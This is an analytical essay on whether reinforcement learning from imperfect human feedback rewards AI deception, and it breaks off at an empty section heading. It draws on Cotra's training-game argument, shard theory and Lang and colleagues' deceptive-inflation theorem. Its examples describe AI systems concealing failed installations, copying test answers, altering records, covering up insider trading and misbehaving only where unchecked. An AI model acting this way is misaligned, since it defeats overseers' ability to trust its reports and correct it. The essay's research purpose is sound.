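# Does imperfect human evaluation make reinforcement learning reward deception?

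## Background: how human judgments become rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's opinions of its behaviour. People compare samples of the system's behaviour and choose the ones they prefer, and training makes that kind of behaviour more common. Developers use RLHF for goals that people can recognise but nobody can write down as a formula, such as a polite and useful answer to a question. It has become a standard step in making chatbots.

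People sometimes misjudge what they see. In 2017 the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind were using the method to train simulated robots, including one that was supposed to grasp an object. The person judging it saw only video. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which earned approval because it looked like a grasp. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes this behaviour and the researchers' fix, which was to add thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

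The trick did no harm, but researchers still retell it because a person's mistake became a reward, and because Ajeya Cotra and others have since argued that fallible evaluators will reward deception on a much larger scale. How far the episode supports their argument depends on how a judgment changes the system and on what "deception" means.

### From a judgment to a changed policy

Researchers call the system being trained the policy. Given a situation x, such as a prompt or the current position of a robot's joints, the policy assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible output y, and it acts by drawing an output from this distribution. Reinforcement learning starts from a base policy. The 2017 robots began by moving at random. A chatbot begins as a language model that has learned to continue text, so it can already do a great deal before any human judges it.

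The rater is the person whose judgment becomes reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind OpenAI's post, the rater watched two short clips and chose the one nearer to the goal. Each judgment was quick, but no one could make enough of them to cover everything a policy does. A simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 judgments, which took one person less than an hour, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated practice. The paper reports human feedback on about 0.1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

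A second network, the reward model, fills the gap by learning to predict the rater. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual recipe for language models, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Every output gets a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B depends only on the gap between their scores:

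P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

If clips A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that the rater is equally likely to choose either. If A scores 1 point higher, the predicted chance that the rater chooses A is about 73%, and if A scores 2 points higher, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The records contain only these choices, so if the rater preferred the clip in which the hand merely blocked the view, the reward model learns to give view-blocking hands high scores, which correctly predict the rater's preference.

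Then comes the reinforcement learning proper. The policy produces an output, the reward model scores it, and a policy-gradient update changes the policy's parameters θ roughly as follows:

change in θ ∝ (r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here b is a baseline, typically the average score in that situation, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to nudge the parameters to make this output more likely. The update makes outputs that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely. The score is a single number that doesn't include the rater's reasons for approving, so a real grasp and an apparent grasp with the same score get the same multiplier.

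*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied this loop to text. Its raters chose the best of four outputs. The reward model started as a copy of the language model, with a new layer added to convert the network's internal representation of a text into a single number. The researchers updated the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization, a policy-gradient algorithm designed to keep each step small. In one version, they also kept collecting judgments during training and periodically retrained the reward model on them. Raters then see the policy's recent behavior, so they may catch a trick it has learned or fall for it again.

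Most such systems also penalise the policy for drifting from a reference model, normally the base policy. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, training maximises the average score minus β × KL(policy ‖ base policy), where the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. An output that the policy now produces ten times as often as the base policy did incurs a penalty of β × ln 10, or about 2.3β, so it has to score at least that much better to make up for the penalty. Optimisation pressure is the amount of drift that training allows in pursuit of reward. It is strong when β is small and, usually, when the training run is long.

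A fooled judgment is one in which the rater approves an output that he or she would reject if fully informed. Nothing in this process distinguishes it from an accurate judgment. A few scattered fooled judgments may average out as noise. The single fixed camera was a worse problem because it fooled raters in the same recognisable kind of case every time, and a reward model can learn such a blind spot as easily as it learns anything else about the rater.

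### Rewards without paid raters

Developers of language models usually hire raters and give them written instructions. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that early projects often asked raters only to pick the best output, which gives a coarse signal, and also describes raters who rank several outputs. Developers can also collect judgments from users, for example through a thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer, and feed them into the reward. These users are unpaid, have no instructions, and may have no way to check the answer.

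In other pipelines, no person judges the individual outputs. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a second language model compares them, and Wang and colleagues point out that the reward then has the same blind spots as that model. For GPT-4, OpenAI used classifiers built on GPT-4 itself to decide whether outputs broke human-written rules. For code and mathematics, developers can often check automatically whether a program passes its tests or a final answer matches the known answer.

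Automatic checks have no beliefs to mislead, but they can still reward the wrong behavior. Wang and colleagues observe that a checker that evaluates only the final answer rewards a correct guess with invented reasoning as much as a real solution. A policy that cheats a unit test exploits a flawed measure without necessarily misleading anyone. Results from training with automatic checks therefore apply to human raters only by analogy, which may not hold.

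### What the robot hand is evidence for

People use "deception" for at least four different things that could have been going on in the 2017 simulation.

| | What it would be in the robot's case | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error that happens to convince | The hand misses, stops in front of the object by chance, and the rater approves | A single clip |
| Misleading behaviour | The hand keeps going there because the false impression earns more reward | The movement spreads as rewards for it come in |
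| Strategic deception | The policy picks the position because it expects the rater to believe the false picture | The choice depends on what the policy can expect the rater to notice |
| Disposition to deceive | On quite different tasks, too, the policy tends to produce false impressions | Misleading behaviour in situations unlike those that earned the reward |

None of these requires a false statement. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the example of a feint in sport, which deceives by movement alone, and also distinguishes misleading someone by accident from deceiving them. We can't tell which of the two happened from one clip of the hand in front of the object. *AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes them by the pattern over time. An error may bring a benefit occasionally, while deception brings it reliably and shows signs of optimisation. By that standard, the robot's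 behaviour was no longer accidental, and neither is that of a chatbot that has learned to sound authoritative on every subject because raters believe authoritative answers. The chatbot's tone may not depend on whether a given answer is true, but when raters believe a false answer because of its tone, the behaviour is misleading regardless of what produced it.

Behavioural definitions of deception cover any systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that these definitions are useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model did what it did. A policy can produce false impressions because training favoured the outputs that produced them, or because it chooses a falsehood for its expected effect on the listener. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) builds this distinction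 into its definition by requiring both a deceptive intention and a belief that the model itself considers false.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the robot's policy represented a camera, a person or a person's beliefs. Random movement, human approval and the update rule are enough to produce the behaviour without such representations. Later papers differ in how they describe the case. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, write that the policy "mistakenly received high reward", which attributes the mistake to the supervisors. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, introduce it as a case where optimisation can lead a model to "deceptively shape what that person sees". The second wording fairly describes the result, but it goes beyond the evidence if read as a description of the policy's reasons.

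Moving the camera could have tested whether the policy was acting strategically. If it had only learned a habit, it would have put the hand in the old place, in plain view from the new angle, whereas a policy that chose positions for their effect on the viewer would have followed the camera, provided it could tell where the camera was. Even following the camera would not be conclusive, because a policy trained with many camera positions might learn to do that as a reflex. Stronger evidence would be the pattern that Ngo and colleagues call situationally-aware reward hacking, in which the policy behaves as intended most of the time and exploits a flaw only where it predicts that no one will detect it.

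Language models sometimes write out their reasoning, which researchers can then read. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recounts an experiment in which a model managed a stock portfolio under pressure from its manager, received an insider tip, and later had to report on its trade. In some runs the reasoning contained the words "I can't admit to acting on insider information", followed by a plan for a cover story. That is much closer to strategic deception than anything the robot did, but it is still open to doubt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a model in a staged scenario may take the prompt as a request to play a deceptive character, without particularly intending to make someone believe something false. When its researchers asked models about the scenarios in MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the larger and newer models generally found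 most of the scenarios unconvincing, and models often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written the prompt.

Even if the stock-trading model did deceive strategically, it did so in one kind of scenario, under pressure that the experimenters had designed, and only some of the time. Showing that it has a disposition to deceive would require evidence from other situations. *Lessons from a Chimp* considers the evidence that models will deceive when told to good, but that evidence only shows that they can deceive, and doesn't establish whether they tend to. We learn even less about disposition from the robot, because OpenAI reports that the white lines fixed "this particular problem" but does not report whether the same policy cut corners on anything else. A policy could also have a disposition to deceive without deceiving strategically. For example, it could habitually make unfinished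 work look finished, across many tasks, without ever forming an expectation about a rater.

### Shard theory

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022 to explain how human values form, is the main challenge to the pessimistic reading of such cases. A shard is an influence on decisions that past reinforcement has built and that certain contexts activate. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Berkeley research centre where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, uses friendship as an example. When a friend smiles, the person's reward centre responds, and credit assignment (which distributes the effect of a reward over the thoughts that led to it) strengthens thoughts such as "tell a joke", which then have more influence in similar company. LessWrong's *Shard Theory*, an entry on the forum that hosted much of the discussion, extends the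 idea to artificial networks, in which circuits that earn reinforcement become more likely to fire again on similar inputs. Pope told the podcast AXRP that he treats brains and networks alike because human learning also runs mostly on reward signals and minimising prediction error. The 2022 version of the theory did not define a shard precisely or give a procedure for finding one in a network, so it is hard to test directly. It still raises a different question about the robot hand, namely which computation moved it, since on this view the reward strengthens that computation whether or not it had anything to do with fooling a person.

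Raters can approve an output because it happened to fool them. The question is whether training on human approval that includes such mistakes gives a model a disposition to deceive, and how many mistakes that would take.

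## The argument that fallible evaluators pay for deception

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) that human feedback would lead a sufficiently capable model to deceive its raters. She argued that a few exploitable mistakes by the raters would be enough to make deception the model's best strategy. Her main subject was whether AI systems might eventually take control from people, but the deception would start earlier, while people still control the training and supply the rewards.

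Cotra imagines a company that trains one large model in stages. The model learns to predict text and images, then to imitate how people use a computer, and then goes through reinforcement learning on tasks that range from mathematics to business advice. People supply much of the reward by judging whether an answer seems true or a plan seems promising. Cotra assumes this produces a model that can do scientific research by itself. She also assumes a "naive" safety effort, in which the company penalises the bad behaviour it notices and tests whether that behaviour has stopped. She doesn't claim these assumptions are true, but she thinks it's important to know what would follow from them.

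Such a model would know a good deal about its raters. Cotra calls this situational awareness, the ability to use facts about oneself and one's circumstances. She compares the model to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect grades. The model could then "play the training game", as she calls it, by making its behaviour look as good as possible to the people who give the reward and knowingly disregarding their intentions whenever that earns more reward.

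Her examples vary in how much deceit they involve. If the Catholic Church had trained a model in the 1400s, the model would probably have received more reward for hiding its evidence that the Earth goes round the Sun than for presenting it. Without saying anything false, a model that runs a supply chain might improve the daily efficiency that raters can see while letting the chain become more vulnerable to rare shortages, which they are less likely to notice.

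In March 2023 Cotra described a clearer case on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A company scores a model on the quality of its code and on how little it spends on experiments. A model that secretly charges some of its computing time to another team can run better experiments and write better code while appearing to spend little. Raters who don't notice the hidden charges will score it above a model that kept to its budget.

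### Five premises

Cotra doesn't set the argument out this way, but to conclude that fallible raters produce deceptive models, it needs five premises:

1. Raters are sometimes fooled.
2. The reward signal preserves those mistakes.
3. In some situations, misleading the rater earns more reward on average than honest work.
4. Training samples the misleading behaviour, meaning that the policy actually produces it and receives the reward.
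5. Rewarding that behaviour builds a disposition to deceive.

The 2017 robot hand illustrates the first four premises on a small scale. Cotra's examples mainly support premise 3, and her account of what a capable model would know is meant to support premise 4. For premise 5, she relies on a more general expectation that a model that has learned some strategy other than plain honesty will keep using it when the stakes are higher.

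Ngo and colleagues give a more specific reason to believe premise 5. They describe their position paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, as contributing conceptual analysis rather than new experiments. They start from the idea that the more consistently a goal goes together with reward, the more likely a policy is to learn it. If raters hold the same false beliefs across many tasks, being convincing will predict reward better than being truthful does, and the policy may learn to be as convincing as possible. The argument therefore depends on raters making consistent mistakes, since scattered ones wouldn't favour any such goal over honesty.

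The evidence for this step is indirect. In the cited experiments, researchers put examples with false labels into a model's prompt. Smaller language models commonly ignored the false labels, while larger ones detected the consistent error and produced more falsehoods. The experiments involved no reward and no change to the model's parameters, so they show that larger models can pick up a consistent mistake from a prompt, but not that rewarding the mistake gives them a new goal.

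Ngo and colleagues cite InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French, to show that trained behaviour can spread beyond its original setting. It is a good example, but it helps both sides. If a habit of pleasing raters can spread from one kind of task to another, so can a habit of honesty, and most training tasks may reward honesty. Ngo and colleagues accept that a policy could learn several goals at once, some of them good, and that these goals would together determine what it does in a new situation.

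Premise 5 has some newer support. Wang and colleagues write that recent evidence suggests reward hacking, meaning exploiting flaws in a reward, is "highly generalizable". But reward hacking includes cheating automatic checks, so this doesn't by itself show that learning to fool people for reward generalises in the same way.

### Why a higher score is not enough

People who find the argument convincing may be accepting either a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that a rater who can be fooled creates some incentive to mislead. The strong claim is that training with any such rater produces deceptive models. Premises 1 to 3 establish the weak claim, because an incentive requires only that some misleading behaviour would get more reward. The strong claim also requires premises 4 and 5 to hold, however rare or small the reward for deception is.

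Cotra explains in a footnote that she uses "incentivized" to mean only that the model would receive more reward for playing the training game than for other patterns of behaviour. She treats whether training would find that pattern as a further question, and believes it would.

Her argument for the incentive compares a policy that is always honest with one that behaves identically except where it can tell that a lie would earn more. The second policy never earns less, and it earns more if the training data contain any situation in which the model could tell that a lie would earn more. I find it hard to dispute that this policy ranks first, but its lead could be tiny. If honest work earns 1 point in each of 10,000 situations, and a lie would earn 2 in one of them, the policy that lies there averages 1.0001 points per situation, a lead of 0.01%.

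Training starts with one model and repeatedly changes it into a slightly different one, so the result depends on the path. Cotra made this point when 80,000 Hours asked where an analogy she has used breaks down. In the analogy, an eight-year-old heir to a huge company interviews adults and hires whichever one performs best to run it, which makes it sound as if training compares all possible policies and selects the best. But a policy-gradient update can only strengthen outputs that the policy has produced. If a policy would tell a particular lie once in a million attempts, and training samples 10,000 outputs in that situation, there is about a 1% chance that the lie ever appears. If it doesn't appear, the reward it would have earned has no direct effect on training.

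Cotra answers that a capable model can work out what would earn the most reward, as it can work out the answer to a mathematical problem, so it doesn't have to stumble on the lie. The essay's *Appendices* add that the model will have read many papers about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, and so might adopt a policy of maximising reward almost at once. This makes premise 4 much more plausible for Cotra's model than for a robot that starts by moving at random. But a model that can work out which lie would be rewarded may not do so. Something in its existing behaviour has to lead it to use the ability for this purpose before reward can strengthen that use.

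Even if training finds and rewards the lie, the model won't necessarily come to value deception or reward. Cotra thinks a model that wanted to help people and a model with some unrelated long-term ambition would both have to play the training game to keep earning the highest reward, and would behave identically during training. When a reader asked why a model should come to care about reward, she replied that she was making a claim about behaviour and was agnostic about what the model would value. Shard theorists, who have a different account of what a reward strengthens, question even the claim about behaviour.

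#### Could honesty win while earning less?

Some researchers have suggested to Cotra that honesty might be easier for a network to learn. A liar has to keep track of what is true as well as what it has said, and people generally find elaborate lies tiring. In the *Appendices*, Cotra concedes that this could decide the matter if an always-honest policy earned almost as much reward as one that played the training game, although she calls that far from certain. She expects the honest policy to earn significantly less, because raters have large blind spots.

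I think this concession matters more than its place in an appendix suggests. If a very small advantage might not be enough, the strong claim isn't established, and the argument depends on how much reward an honest model would give up. Cotra gives reasons to think the amount is large but doesn't estimate it.

A related suggestion is that a model might learn honesty early, when it is still bad at deceiving people, and keep the habit later. Most children learn not to steal at an age when adults easily catch them, and most don't grow up to steal whenever they could get away with it. Cotra doubts that the habit would survive consistent and significant rewards for deception. She also thinks the comparison is misleading, since a model that has already read much of the internet is hardly impressionable in the way a child is. Her second reply seems weaker to me, because a model could know a lot about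 deception without being inclined to practise it, just as many honest adults know a lot about theft.

Cotra would change her mind if a particular kind of experiment succeeded many times in different domains. Researchers would first show that a model has some ability, such as recognising the colour red. They would then set up a reward that favours using it, such as a reward for approaching red objects. Finally, they would correctly predict that the model will do some other specific thing, such as approaching purple objects. Cotra reasons that anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the training game is claiming to know a particular way in which training falls short of the highest reward. But we can be unsure whether training will reach the highest-scoring strategy without knowing what it will reach instead. Failing her test would show that we are bad at predicting the shortfall, but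 there could still be one.

### Punishing the deception that raters catch

Cotra argues that giving the model a negative reward when evaluators catch it deceiving may teach it which kinds of deception to avoid, without stopping it from using the others.

Her example runs over a few days. On Wednesday a model has to write a program, and instead of solving the problem it copies the answers to the tests that the program has to pass. It also alters some financial records so that it appears to have made more money than it did. Both tricks earn a reward. On Thursday someone notices that the program doesn't work and replaces the reward for copying the tests with a penalty, but nobody notices the altered records. By Friday the model is writing its programs properly. Three rules that the model might have learned fare very differently on this feedback:

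| Rule | Copying the tests (penalised) | Altering the records (rewarded) |
|---|---|---|
| Never mislead anyone | Avoids the penalty | Misses the reward |
| Mislead whenever it looks useful | Incurs the penalty | Earns the reward |
| Mislead only where people are unlikely to check | Avoids the penalty | Earns the reward |

The selective rule does best on both counts, but it is the hardest to follow because the model has to predict what people will check. A less capable model might do better by always being honest than by relying on predictions that are often wrong.

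Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra for 80,000 Hours, suggested that the outcome might depend on whether people catch more than half of the deception. Cotra thought that was too crude. If people caught a random 70% of it, the model might well learn that deception doesn't increase its reward overall. In practice, they will catch the obvious cases that someone checks the next day and miss those that only a proper audit would uncover, so the model can learn the difference. She expected a messy combination, perhaps with some general aversion to deception and some preference for the kinds that had earned rewards, which is a less definite claim than that punishment produces better liars.

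Other remedies, she argues, change what the model has to do to earn the highest reward without making honesty the best way to do it. The *Appendices* go through several of them:

- **Better raters.** The model could talk to third-graders while sixth-graders judge its honesty, then to sixth-graders while ninth-graders judge it, and so on up. It might learn that someone better informed is always checking. But a model with situational awareness would know that the company eventually runs out of better-informed people, and could learn to satisfy the best ones available.
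- **More varied raters.** Their individual biases might partly cancel out, and a model that was unsure who would judge it might be less manipulative. It could still look for clues about the rater, or rely on methods such as flattery that work on nearly everyone.
- **Staged temptations.** Engineers could give the model apparent opportunities to cheat and penalise it for taking them. This would deter some cheating, since the model couldn't be sure which opportunities were real. However, it might discover a security flaw using knowledge that no engineer has, and conclude that nobody could have planted it.
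- **Required justifications.** These would work well in mathematics, where people can check a proof, and less well in economics or policy, where a persuasive argument can easily be wrong.

Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment that shows another difficulty with justifications. When the correct answer in a series of examples had always been "A", language models followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern. A rater who rewarded these explanations would have rewarded accounts that left out what had influenced the answer. The models may not have intended to mislead anyone.

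The listed remedies look weak mainly because Cotra assumes a model that understands its raters and its own training very well. With a less capable model, each remedy could remove most of the opportunities to deceive that the model would recognise. She accepts that the remedies would probably eliminate most everyday bad behaviour, as far as the company could tell.

That last qualification makes the question difficult to settle by watching a model. Ngo and colleagues point out that supervisors will find it hard to tell whether a policy has improved or has merely learned which misbehaviour goes unnoticed. They mention a precursor from 2001, in which self-copying computer programs evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resume it afterwards. Selection alone produced this behaviour in programs that had no understanding of the people running the experiment, so even clear evidence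 of selective misbehaviour wouldn't prove that a model was reasoning about its raters.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people have very different intuitions about how strict the feedback has to be. Some believe that if raters slip up even once in 10,000 cases, a model that exploits the slip will outperform an honest one, and that nobody can avoid such slips when judging a model much smarter than they are. Others think the feedback can be less strict. A parent doesn't notice every piece of candy a child takes, but a child who is usually caught may still come to feel that going behind people's backs is wrong. Cotra said in 2023 that the issue was very unclear and that there was little experimental work on it. She proposed training models under raters with different error rates to see whether a few mistakes spoil the result.

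### Aims that don't conflict with reward

One reader who commented on the essay granted that human feedback would probably reward a model for hiding its failures, but thought that Cotra had overlooked how much else the model would learn from it. Many human aims, the reader argued, never conflict with maximising reward. Raters don't reward a model for hurting people, torturing kittens or making the raters predictably less happy. These aims are simple and the feedback on them is consistent, so they should make up a large part of what the model learns early on. To seize power, the model would then have to overcome many of its own motives.

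Cotra's direct reply was mostly about timing. She expects situational awareness to develop early, when a model is still a collection of rules of thumb without any particular objective. She thinks that from then on, training will push the model's motives towards whatever makes it play the training game. That doesn't explain why aims that never reduce the model's reward would disappear.

Cotra came closer to an answer in another exchange, where she said that in practically every complex task, a model could do slightly better by thinking about the reward and being a little less than fully forthright. It could tell raters what they want to hear, play to their biases or cover up small flaws in its work. She was replying to a reader who had suggested that pleasing people and earning reward would conflict only through rare accidents, such as an operator's error. If she is right, the example of one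 slip in 10,000 is far too optimistic, because the rewards for deception would be small but nearly constant.

The reader's list should be shorter. Cotra gives examples of harms that people tend to underestimate, such as air pollution that slightly affects many people, and a model could get more reward by causing such harm if its raters overlooked it. Aversion to open cruelty is a safer example, since there is no obvious reason why raters would reward cruelty. Constant small rewards for slight dishonesty wouldn't have to weaken that aversion. They could produce a model that reliably refuses to hurt anyone but still tells its raters that unfinished work is finished.

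## When misleading an evaluator earns more than honest work

Whether misleading a rater pays depends on how often it works, what it costs when it fails and what honest work would have earned instead. Suppose that an attempt to mislead succeeds with probability q and then earns 1 point, and that it loses c points if the rater catches it. Honest work on the same task earns h points on average. Misleading earns q − (1 − q)c on average, which is more than h when

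q > (h + c) / (1 + c)

The right-hand side is the break-even rate. The values in this table are illustrative, not measurements.

| Task | Reward for honest work (h) | Break-even rate with no penalty (c = 0) | Break-even rate with a penalty of 1 (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.6 | 60% | 80% |
| Hard | 0.1 | 10% | 55% |

On the hard task, if failed attempts to mislead the rater carry no penalty, misleading earns more than honest work when it succeeds more than 10% of the time. If the penalty is as large as the reward, it must succeed more than 55% of the time. If honest work always earned the full point, misleading would have to succeed every time just to match it, whatever the penalty.

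Penalties become less effective as misleading the rater becomes more reliable, because the rater seldom imposes them. If attempts to mislead on the hard task succeed 95% of the time, the penalty c has to exceed 17 before honest work earns more.

The value of h also depends on when the policy chooses. A policy can try honest work first and consider misleading the rater only if that fails. The honest option is then to admit the failure, which may earn nothing. With h = 0 and c = 1, the break-even rate is only 50%. Suppose that on the moderate task honest work succeeds 60% of the time and earns 1 point, while an admitted failure earns 0. Suppose also that attempts to mislead succeed 70% of the time, which is below the 80% break-even rate in the table. A policy that always misleads then earns 0.4 on average, and one that is always honest earns 0.6, but one that tries honest work first and covers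 up only its failures earns 0.76.

So premise 3 can hold even when the rater is fairly careful and fooling them is no easier than doing the task, if admitting failure earns very little reward.

### Observed return and true return

The simple model takes q as given. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead derives the incentive to mislead from what the rater sees and what the rater believes about whatever they don't see.

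In this model, the rater compares trajectories (whole sequences of events) but sees only partial evidence of them, such as a log file. Each trajectory has a true return, the total reward a fully informed rater would give it. The rater considers which trajectories could have produced the log and averages their true returns, giving more weight to trajectories that seem more likely. The rater judges the log by this average, called the observed return.

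Ordinary RLHF assumes that the rater has seen everything. Lang and colleagues prove that it therefore learns the observed return if it has unlimited comparisons and the same state always produces the same observation. The policy that maximizes observed return is the one that looks best to the rater. J denotes a policy's average true return, and J_obs denotes its average observed return.

The overestimation error of a trajectory is the amount by which its observed return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the observed return falls short. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of failure, in each case comparing a policy with one that is best by true return:

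- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher observed return.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true return.

Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, explained both terms to podcast host Daniel Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* with an example from his childhood. His parents wanted him to clean the house, and he wanted to play. Sweeping dirt under the couch would be deceptive inflation, because the house would look cleaner than it was. Overjustification would be carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so his parents could see him working. They would learn something true, but the cleaning would take longer and he would disturb them while they tried to watch television.

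The main theorem about ordinary RLHF, Theorem 4.5, covers cases where no policy both looks best and is truly best. In those cases, a policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error equals J_obs − J, the gap between how good the policy looks and how good it is. A policy that looks better than the truly best one but is actually worse must have a larger gap. Either its overestimation error is higher than the best policy's, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation error is lower, which is overjustification.

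The theorem only classifies what goes wrong when RLHF selects the wrong policy. How often that happens and how much worse the selected policy is depend on the task and on the rater's beliefs.

### Hiding a failed installation

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The rater sees only the log. The agent can install CUDA normally, so that the log records success or failure. It can also add an instruction that discards error messages, so that the log still records a success but not a failure. Or it can stop after installing the driver.

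The agent earns 1 point for installing the driver and another 10 for installing CUDA. If the CUDA installation fails, the agent loses 5 points if the log shows the failure and 5 + d points if the agent hides it, where d is how much the rater minds the concealment.

Suppose the log shows that the driver installed correctly and contains nothing about CUDA. The agent may have stopped there, for a true return of 1, or it may have hidden a failure, for a true return of 1 − (5 + d). If s is the rater's suspicion, meaning the probability that he or she gives to a hidden failure, the observed return is 1 − s(5 + d). A failure that appears in the log has a return of 1 − 5 = −4. The silent log therefore looks better than the honest one when

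s < 5 / (5 + d)

With d = 1, the threshold is about 83%. Even a rater who is 80% sure that the agent has hidden a failure gives the silent log −3.8 and the honest log −4. The honest log scores lower because its failure is certain and is penalized almost as heavily as a hidden one, while there may be no failure behind the silent log. If the rater penalized concealment much more heavily, with d = 45, the honest log would score higher whenever the rater's suspicion exceeded 10%.

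The policy has to choose whether to discard errors before it knows if the installation will work, so what matters is the average over successes and failures. Here are the returns when the installation has an even chance of success, the rater's suspicion is 50% and d = 1:

| After installing the driver, the agent | True return | Observed return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
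| Installs CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors because it looks 1 point better than honest logging, although it is actually half a point worse. Its average overestimation error is 1.5, compared with zero for honest logging, so this is deceptive inflation. As with the strategy that earns the most reward in the simple model, the agent does the work when it can and misleads the rater only about failures.

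Making the rater more suspicious can cause the opposite problem, called overjustification. Suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of success, so the agent should stop after installing the driver. Stopping leaves the same silent log as a hidden failure. A rater who thinks a silent log has a 90% chance of hiding a failure gives it an observed return of −4.4, while an attempted installation with honest logging averages −2.5. RLHF therefore selects the installation, which will probably fail, because honest logging shows the rater that no failure was hidden. The true return falls from 1 to −2.5.

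In a second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default setting logs only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves the same log as no installation. If the rater readily assumes that silence means success, RLHF selects the policy that skips the installation, because skipping it can't produce a visible failure. If the rater is more doubtful, RLHF selects a verbose setting that proves the installation worked but fills the log with text the rater doesn't want. With a 50% chance of a successful installation and a 1-point penalty for the clutter, RLHF switches from the verbose setting to skipping the installation when the rater thinks there is a 30% chance that silence means success. RLHF never selects the quiet installation, which the rater would prefer, however much the rater trusts a silent log.

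Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by simulation, fitting a reward to a simulated rater's choice probabilities and computing the best policy for it. The results matched the formula for the CUDA example exactly and differed from the NumPy formula in four settings. The simulation involved no people or language models, so it confirms the algebra but can't show that real raters interpret a silent log this way.

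### What the rater would need to know

Lang and colleagues prove that the gap between observed and true return disappears if the rater knows exactly which policy produced the log and reasons perfectly about it. They call this case unrealistic, but it helps explain the incentive to mislead. Their rater instead judges each log with fixed beliefs about how agents behave, and the policy can change its behaviour without changing those beliefs.

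Suppose the rater in the CUDA example discovered that the agent always attempts the installation and always hides its failures. The rater would then be 100% sure that a silent log hid a failure, the silent log would be worth −5, and the agent would no longer gain by hiding failures. But if the agent responded by logging its failures, a rater who noticed the improvement would have reason to become less suspicious, and once suspicion fell below 83%, the agent would again gain by hiding them. Collecting fresh judgments during training, as some developers do, could therefore make the incentive to hide failures disappear and return repeatedly.

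Lang and colleagues also tried giving the learning algorithm an exact account of what the rater could see and believed. This led to the right policy in three of the four cases where ordinary RLHF had chosen the wrong one, although they attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the CUDA example with even odds because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors, so the algorithm couldn't learn from the rater's choices that the two were worth the same. The method also needs a complete description of the rater's beliefs, which would be hard to obtain for anything more complicated than these examples.

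Better judgment by the rater can't always solve the problem either, because sometimes no pattern of choices by the rater would make training favour the best behaviour. Suppose outcomes B and C look identical to the rater, and aiming for C is best, but an agent aiming for C occasionally ends up with A. If the rater prefers the appearance of B and C to that of A, training favours aiming for B, which produces the preferred appearance every time. If the rater prefers A, training favours aiming for A.

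The theorem makes strong assumptions about the rater and the policy. It assumes that the rater calculates an expected return for each log and chooses between logs on that basis, with some randomness. Lang and colleagues accept that people don't do this, but they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. The theorem also assumes that the policy is the best possible one for the observed return, which real training may never achieve.

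### Deception without a motive

Emmons told Filan that the definition of deceptive inflation leaves out the agent's internal processes by design, so it covers agents that learn by trial and error and have no model of the human's mind. The term therefore describes a kind of misleading behaviour, and we can't use the theorem to determine whether a policy deceives strategically or would mislead anyone on a different task.

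The definition also depends on how well the human forms beliefs. Emmons considered a robot that opens a refrigerator door, leading a confused human to conclude that the robot has cleaned the whole house. He thought the definition matched ordinary usage best when applied to the result of optimisation. Training would favour opening the door only if the human's mistake earned the robot more approval.

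Filan raised a more awkward case, in which an ideal policy might do its job so well that it also tells the human many things that are difficult to explain. A policy that told the human less could then count as deceptive merely because it was worse at explaining them. Emmons replied that he and his colleagues had considered using other policies as the standard of comparison, but found that this changed the definition's meaning too much. He also believed the theorem would no longer hold for an arbitrary standard.

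Several of the paper's smaller examples suggest further caution about the word "deceptive". In one, RLHF selects a policy that is better than it looks, though not the best available. In another, it selects the best policy even though the rater overestimates it. The reward depends on how good the result looks, so misleading the rater increases it only when that makes the result look better. A policy can therefore earn extra reward by creating false impressions, even though no part of the reward is specific to deception.

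### How strongly optimisation uses an advantage

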